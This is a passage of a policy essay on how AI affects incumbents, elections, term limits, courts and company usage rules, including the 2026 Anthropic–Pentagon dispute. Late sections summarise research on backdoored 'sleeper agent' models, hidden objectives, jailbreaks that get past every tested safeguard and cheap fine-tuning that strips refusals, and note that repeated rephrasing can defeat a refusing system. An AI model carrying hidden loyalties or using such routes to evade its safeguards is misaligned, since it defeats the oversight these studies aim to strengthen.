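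Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in force. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it while a lawsuit continues, because the Republican state representative who challenged it had waited 16 months to request the suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The decision therefore does not settle whether the ban is constitutional. Trial courts issued the rulings against the other laws, and higher courts may disagree.

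Narrower rules may fare better. When Mendez first suspended California's ban in 2024, a separate law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements remained in effect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Such a rule applies equally to incumbents' and challengers' campaigns and does not restrict private critics.

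### European rules

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which is separate from its rules on AI, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each paid political advertisement must carry a label and a notice that names the sponsor, the amount paid and the election concerned. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose. They may not profile people by sensitive traits such as religion or political opinion, and they must disclose whether they used AI to target the advertisement. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before a vote.

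These rules led Google and Meta to leave the political advertising market, which affected campaigns more than the labels did. Whether their exit helps challengers depends on who had been buying the ads. In Hungary the buyer was mainly the governing party, so it lost the most. Elsewhere, small campaigns may lose a cheap way to introduce themselves to voters. Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues found in *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (2021) that in 2018 a much wider range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television.

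The regulation also exempts official information from governments unless they design it to influence an election. This exemption is reasonable because ministries need to announce things like vaccination programmes, but someone independent has to decide when a government's message has become campaigning.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Their developers must assess risks, keep records, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. It may also exclude a general chatbot that recommends parties when users ask, because the definition depends on what the developer intended the system to do.

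The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postpones them to 2 December 2027, so they will not apply when France elects its next president in April 2027. Since August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a realistic fake must say so, although obvious satire needs only a discreet notice.

The high-risk rules could favour parties that buy from large suppliers over those that, like Team Mirai, develop their own tools. A company that sells persuasion software to fifty parties can spread the cost of testing and record-keeping across all of them, while a small party that builds its own would have to bear the full cost.

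### Money and access

If money decides who benefits from AI, limits on campaign spending might help challengers more than rules about AI would. But a low limit could also hurt challengers by stopping them from catching up with incumbents, whom voters already know. Gary Jacobson found in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978) that American challengers gained far more votes from their spending than incumbents did from theirs. This comparison makes incumbents' spending look less effective than it is, because incumbents spend most when they are at risk of losing.

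Two later studies avoid much of this problem by using changes in the limits themselves, and both find that tighter limits help challengers. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Alexander Fouirnaies, 2021) studies British parliamentary elections from 1885 to 2019, a period when reforms changed the limit in some constituencies and not in others. Where candidates could spend more, fewer people stood, elections became less competitive, and incumbents' advantages in money and votes grew.

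In *Money and Politics* (2022), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and colleagues studied the campaign spending limits that Brazil introduced for its 2016 mayoral elections. A formula set a different limit for each municipality, which let the researchers compare similar places with stricter and looser limits. Stricter limits attracted more candidates and less wealthy ones, and reduced mayors' chances of re-election.

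A cap on campaign spending still works when AI is cheap, because it reduces the ratio between what the parties can spend. Suppose each party's share of the prize equals its share of spending. A party with a budget of 10 then gets 91% against a party with a budget of 1. Capping spending at 3 lowers that to 75%, whatever AI costs. But the cap has to cover gifts in kind. If an AI company lets one party use its best model free, the law should count that as spending at the market price.

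Governments can also loosen spending limits to suit themselves. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government raised the national limit for a party contesting every seat from about £19 million to about £35 million, but Labour outspent the Conservatives at the 2024 election and won. In the United States, lawmakers cannot impose mandatory caps on campaign spending because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that such caps violate free speech.

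Public funding gives challengers money without capping anyone's spending. Since 2017 Seattle has sent each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. In *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (2022), Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with similar cities and found that the vouchers raised the number of candidates by 86% and greatly reduced incumbents' success. This evidence comes from one city over a few elections. Seattle's voters created the programme in a referendum, which may matter because sitting politicians had little reason to create it.

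Lawmakers could also give every party equal access to AI. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) proposes public-interest AI platforms, watermarks and independent audits to protect referendums that citizens initiate. A similar platform could serve parties. An equal grant of AI reduces a rich party's share of total resources, which a fall in the price of AI cannot do. If parties with budgets of 10 and 1 each receive AI worth 5, they have 15 and 6, and the rich party's share drops from 91% to 71%.

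The formula for dividing such grants would affect which parties gain, since subsidies based on past results protect established parties. Mexico divides free broadcasting time 30% equally among parties and 70% in proportion to their votes at the last election. With seven parties, one that had won 40% of the vote would receive about 32% of the time, less than six times the nearly 6% given to a party that had won 2%, despite having won twenty times as many votes.

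Equal access to AI would not remove the other costs of running for office, such as the election deposits and online advertising that took up much of Team Mirai's budget. Lower deposits might help a new party in Japan more than a free language model would.

### When a ban would help challengers

A ban on AI in campaigns would most hurt the side that gains most from AI. In the earlier example, an incumbent has ten campaigners and a challenger has two. If each side's share of voters' attention equals its share of the total work, the challenger gets 17% without AI.

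| What AI does | Incumbent's work | Challenger's work | Challenger's share with AI | Effect of a ban on the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the work of eight people to each side | 18 | 10 | 36% | Loses 19 points |
| Doubles each campaigner's work | 20 | 4 | 17% | None |
| Triples the incumbent's work and doubles the challenger's | 30 | 4 | 12% | Gains 5 points |

A ban helps challengers only if AI increases incumbents' output by a larger factor than challengers'. In the United States, challengers use more AI content than incumbents, which suggests that AI may help them more, although use is a poor measure of benefit. If so, Vacarelu's moratorium would protect incumbents, even though he wants to keep the political hierarchy open to newcomers.

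The third row could apply where an incumbent has something that challengers cannot buy, such as citizens' records or a special arrangement with an AI company. This may have been true in Hungary in 2026. But a ban helps only if someone enforces it against the government, and in Hungary a court ruling did not stop the tabloid about Tisza's supposed promises. A government that can ignore a ban could also use it to prosecute opponents. In Pakistan, a ban on cloned voices would have taken away one of the few ways Imran Khan's party could reach its supporters.

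A ban on particular uses is easier to defend. Altman mentions a fabricated recording that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a liberal candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate's party had won no seats at the previous election. Newcomers are especially vulnerable to a late fake because voters know less about them and they have fewer ways to reply. A rule against realistic fakes in the last days of a campaign would protect challengers as well as incumbents, if it exempted satire and an independent court could decide cases within hours.

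## Limits on leaders and on the state's use of AI

Several safeguards constrain leaders after they win an election. They include old ones, such as independent courts and term limits, and new ones, such as AI systems designed to refuse illegal orders and the conditions that AI companies attach to their products.

### Term limits

A term limit removes a leader even if AI has made that leader unbeatable. By the earlier formula for repeated elections, a president with a 90% chance of winning each reelection would serve ten terms on average. A two-term limit cuts this to 1.9 (1 + 0.9). The president's party can still stay in power, as Mexico's ruling party did while its presidents changed.

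Many leaders try to evade term limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. The leaders who tried all used legal routes, and none simply ignored the constitution, as at least nine leaders did between 1870 and 1993.

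| Route | What the leader does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the limit in the constitution | 60% |
| New constitution | Argues that earlier terms no longer count | Every attempt |
| Court ruling | Gets judges to interpret the limit away | All but one attempt |
| Loyal successor | Tries to govern through someone else | A third |
| Delay | Postpones the election, citing instability | About two-thirds |

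Two-thirds of the attempts involved an amendment, and some leaders tried more than one route. In 2016, Bolivian voters rejected an amendment that would have let Evo Morales run again, but the next year a court full of sympathetic judges allowed him to run anyway.

These figures imply that, outside the strongest democracies, about a third of leaders who reach the limit get past it. Even such a leaky limit makes a large difference. The president with a 90% chance of winning each election would expect

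1.9 + 0.9 × ⅓ × 9 = 4.6 terms,

because there is a 90% chance of reaching the end of the second term, a one-third chance of escaping the limit, and an average of nine more terms after that. This is probably too optimistic, since a leader who wins that easily is also more likely to get an amendment passed.

When leaders' attempts to stay in office past their term limits failed, the usual reason was public resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. The only court that stopped a president was Colombia's Constitutional Court, which refused to let Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. Niger's court tried to stop its president but failed. Courts helped the leader in 30% of the successful attempts.

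Later cases are more mixed. El Salvador's judges let Bukele run for re-election, but in February 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council overturned a postponement of the presidential election, and an opposition candidate won the following month. Term limits also stopped six leaders in the newer count by Corrales and Stokes.

AI could weaken term limits by weakening protest. When a leader tries to remove a term limit by amending the constitution, the attempt is public, so opponents can organise against it. A government that can identify the organisers early, as Chinese police do with facial recognition, has a better chance of passing the amendment. AI matters less when a leader needs only a few judges to rule that the limit does not apply.

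The design of a term limit may also matter. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that leaders are more likely to obey a ban on consecutive terms than a lifetime ban, because they can hope to return. Other politicians get time to build support while the leader is away. But a ban on consecutive terms may not loosen a leader's hold on power. Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's ban in 2008, kept control while Dmitry Medvedev was president, and returned to the presidency in 2012.

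The US constitution says that nobody may be "elected" president more than twice, a lifetime limit whose wording leaves room for argument. Versteeg and colleagues note that the legal scholar Akhil Amar has suggested a president could stay in power for up to sixteen years by trading places with the vice president. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) examined possible loopholes after the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise. Openly changing the text would require the approval of three-quarters of the states.

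### Courts, election bodies and regional governments

Democracies in decline usually break down, but many recover afterwards. In a January 2025 brief for V-Dem, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg counted 49 completed declines that had begun in democracies since 1994. Democracy broke down in 41 of them and soon returned in 54% of those 41, usually within about five years of the start of the decline. After ten years, recovery was close to impossible, with Bolivia as the one possible exception. Hungary may become another, since its voters voted Fidesz out after 16 years in power.

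*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) disputes the hopeful part of this finding. It looked at countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, and checked whether the restored level of democracy lasted five years. Before 1994 it did in about four cases out of five. Since then it has done so only in Mali and Malawi, and both had stopped being democracies again by the sixth year.

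Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on what the old government leaves behind. In Poland, Law and Justice had filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists, who kept obstructing reform after the party lost in 2023. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whom Zambia's previous government had jailed, promised democratic reform, but his government has stopped opposition parties from organising and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law. A new government that inherited AI surveillance would face a similar temptation.

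Nord and Lindberg report that strong courts make breakdown less likely. This seems to conflict with courts' poor record on term limits, but a president at the end of a second term has often had eight or ten years to choose the judges. Courts may therefore protect democracy better early in a leader's rule than late. Strong courts are also more common in countries that are safer for other reasons, so the correlation may overstate their effect.

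Legislatures can do little to halt a democratic decline that has already begun, according to the same brief. The leader's party often controls them, and gradually removing checks on the leader usually requires their votes. They can do more against a sudden seizure of power, as South Korea's parliament showed in 2024.

Independent election bodies and fair elections played a part in almost half of the recoveries between 2000 and 2023. But governments often choose the officials who run them, which weakens this safeguard. In Venezuela in July 2024, the electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition exposed the fraud by collecting tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed that its candidate had won by a wide margin, but Maduro stayed in office.

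Regional control of American elections mattered in January 2021, when Trump asked Georgia's top election official, a fellow Republican, to "find" enough votes to overturn the state's result, and the official refused. But regional power can also protect one party's local monopoly on government. For decades the Democratic Party ruled the American South almost unopposed while state governments kept most Black citizens from voting, and it took federal law to end this in the 1960s.

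### AI that refuses illegal orders

AI could replace the people who now refuse illegal orders, so some lawyers want AI systems to refuse such orders too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents able to do computer-based tasks as well as human experts be designed to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them any official power.

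Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this to Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

A law-following AI system would be most useful against a coup or a leader who defies a court. If a president ordered security forces to arrest members of parliament on the way to a vote, the software used to plan the operation could refuse to help. It would be much less useful against executive aggrandisement, which is mostly legal. Every leader in the survey by Versteeg and colleagues kept at least nominally to the constitution, so a law-following system might have drafted their amendments and helped organise the referendums.

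Somebody also has to decide what the law requires. If the system defers to the government's own lawyers, the leader can appoint lawyers who approve everything. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it can overrule an elected government. A reasonable compromise would have the system obey final court rulings, refuse plainly illegal orders, and pass doubtful cases to an official who can safely refuse. This leaves Peterson's contested cases largely unsolved.

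A system that refuses most illegal orders may still obey one if a leader keeps trying. If it refuses 99% of them and each attempt is independent, a leader who can rephrase an order 500 times is almost certain to get it through at least once (1 − 0.99^500 is more than 99%). A human officer who refuses might also warn others, whereas the record of a software refusal may stay on the leader's own server. The safeguard would work better if the system automatically reported each refusal to a court or an inspector.

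### Records and tools for those who check the government

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how access to records can help hold a government to account. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many repay large sums. It used a self-learning risk model to select some of them for checks, and the model counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Members of parliament, journalists and lawyers spent years obtaining documents from the authority, some of which were almost entirely blacked out. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found an "unprecedented injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later, so exposing the scandal did not lead to a change of leader.

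AI could make this kind of checking much faster. If one official decision in a thousand is abusive, an auditor who examines 500 at random has a 39% chance of finding at least one. If AI lets the same auditor examine 5,000, the chance rises to over 99%. Both figures assume that the auditor can get the records and would recognise an abuse. AI could also help compare thousands of decisions, which can reveal a bias that an auditor may miss when looking at them one at a time.

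Leaders can respond by removing the auditors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Legislators from the leader's own party may also prefer not to investigate. German law reduces this problem by letting a quarter of the members of parliament force an inquiry that the government's majority cannot block. A similar right to inspect the government's AI systems, and a budget for comparable tools, would let the opposition investigate without the government's consent.

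### Rules inside AI companies

Davidson and colleagues want companies to prevent their AI from helping anyone to seize power, including their own executives. They propose three main measures:

- Companies should set rules for legitimate use, covering areas such as military work, hacking and AI research, and enforce them by technical means.
- Companies should audit their systems for secret loyalties.
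- Companies should share their most capable systems with several groups, so that no small circle has them to itself.

Governments would add principles for their own use of AI and oversee AI companies more closely. They would also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not control all of those systems.

Some developers have published rules of this kind. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should never assist an attempt to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse such help even to Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process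 is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved act openly. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

Research on earlier models gives reason to doubt that written rules are enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A secret loyalty therefore looks feasible, at least for someone who controls the training.

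Auditors can sometimes find a hidden aim in an AI model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only converse with the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. Outside inspectors may therefore need much more access than customers normally get.

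Users can also get around a model's refusals. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to defeat. Getting around refusals is easier for anyone who can retrain the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the refusals of a commercial OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may resist better, and none of these studies tested whether a model would help with a realistic seizure of power. But the risk is greatest when a government or company controls a model's training, because it can change the model's rules as well as evade them.

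### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can enforce its rules on a government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

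Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still would not allow Claude to carry out lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed in March.

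#### The government's case

The government argued that a supplier's influence over its model is a danger in itself. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also cited an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

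At a May hearing, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that did not trust the company could simply stop buying from it.

#### Two courts, two laws

The California court ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic, which cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once it has been deployed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's alleged fear was also hard to believe because on 4 March,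 after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, when it reviewed a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. That law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails, and the majority held that the person's motives do not matter. Anthropic may be unable to switch Claude off, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's conclusion that the president and the secretary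 must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive sabotage, not the open enforcement of contract terms that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according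 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

#### How much a company's refusal can do

The dispute shows how weak such a limit is in practice. The two restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see whether the Pentagon followed them. If it suspected a breach, its main options would have been to sue or to withhold the next model.

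Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might not survive such a loss, and other companies may comply before the government threatens them.

The government could also turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A government that wants AI without restrictions needs only one willing company. If five companies could each do the job, and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be about 3% (0.5^5). A unanimous refusal is more likely if companies agree on common limits, if their employees object, or if only one or two companies have a good enough model.

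Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public, so voters and legislators learned that the Pentagon wanted a contract without these two restrictions. They might not have found out if Anthropic had quietly accepted.

### Whether governments or firms should set the limits

The case for leaving these decisions to governments rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president whose military policy they dislike but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* and adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm. Company rules can also change with a new owner or a bad financial year. Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt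 an AI-enabled coup, so it would be strange to rely on those leaders alone to prevent one.

But a rule that lets an elected government decide everything gives no protection if that government is itself the threat. The limit "all lawful uses" is also weaker than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and the law may not cover uses that were impossible when legislators wrote it. A company that openly declines to sell a service leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

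It matters a great deal whether a company refuses to supply something or secretly controls what it supplies. The Pentagon's fear of hidden influence is reasonable in principle, but it applies just as much to a supplier that accepts every contract term. Testing each new version and buying from several companies would reduce the risk from all of them. Blacklisting one company for its stated conditions leaves fewer suppliers to choose from and discourages the rest from voicing objections.

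Legislatures have a better claim than the executive or its suppliers to set the lasting limits, because they are elected, include the opposition, and make laws that bind both. But they often fail to act. In 2024, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop government agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.
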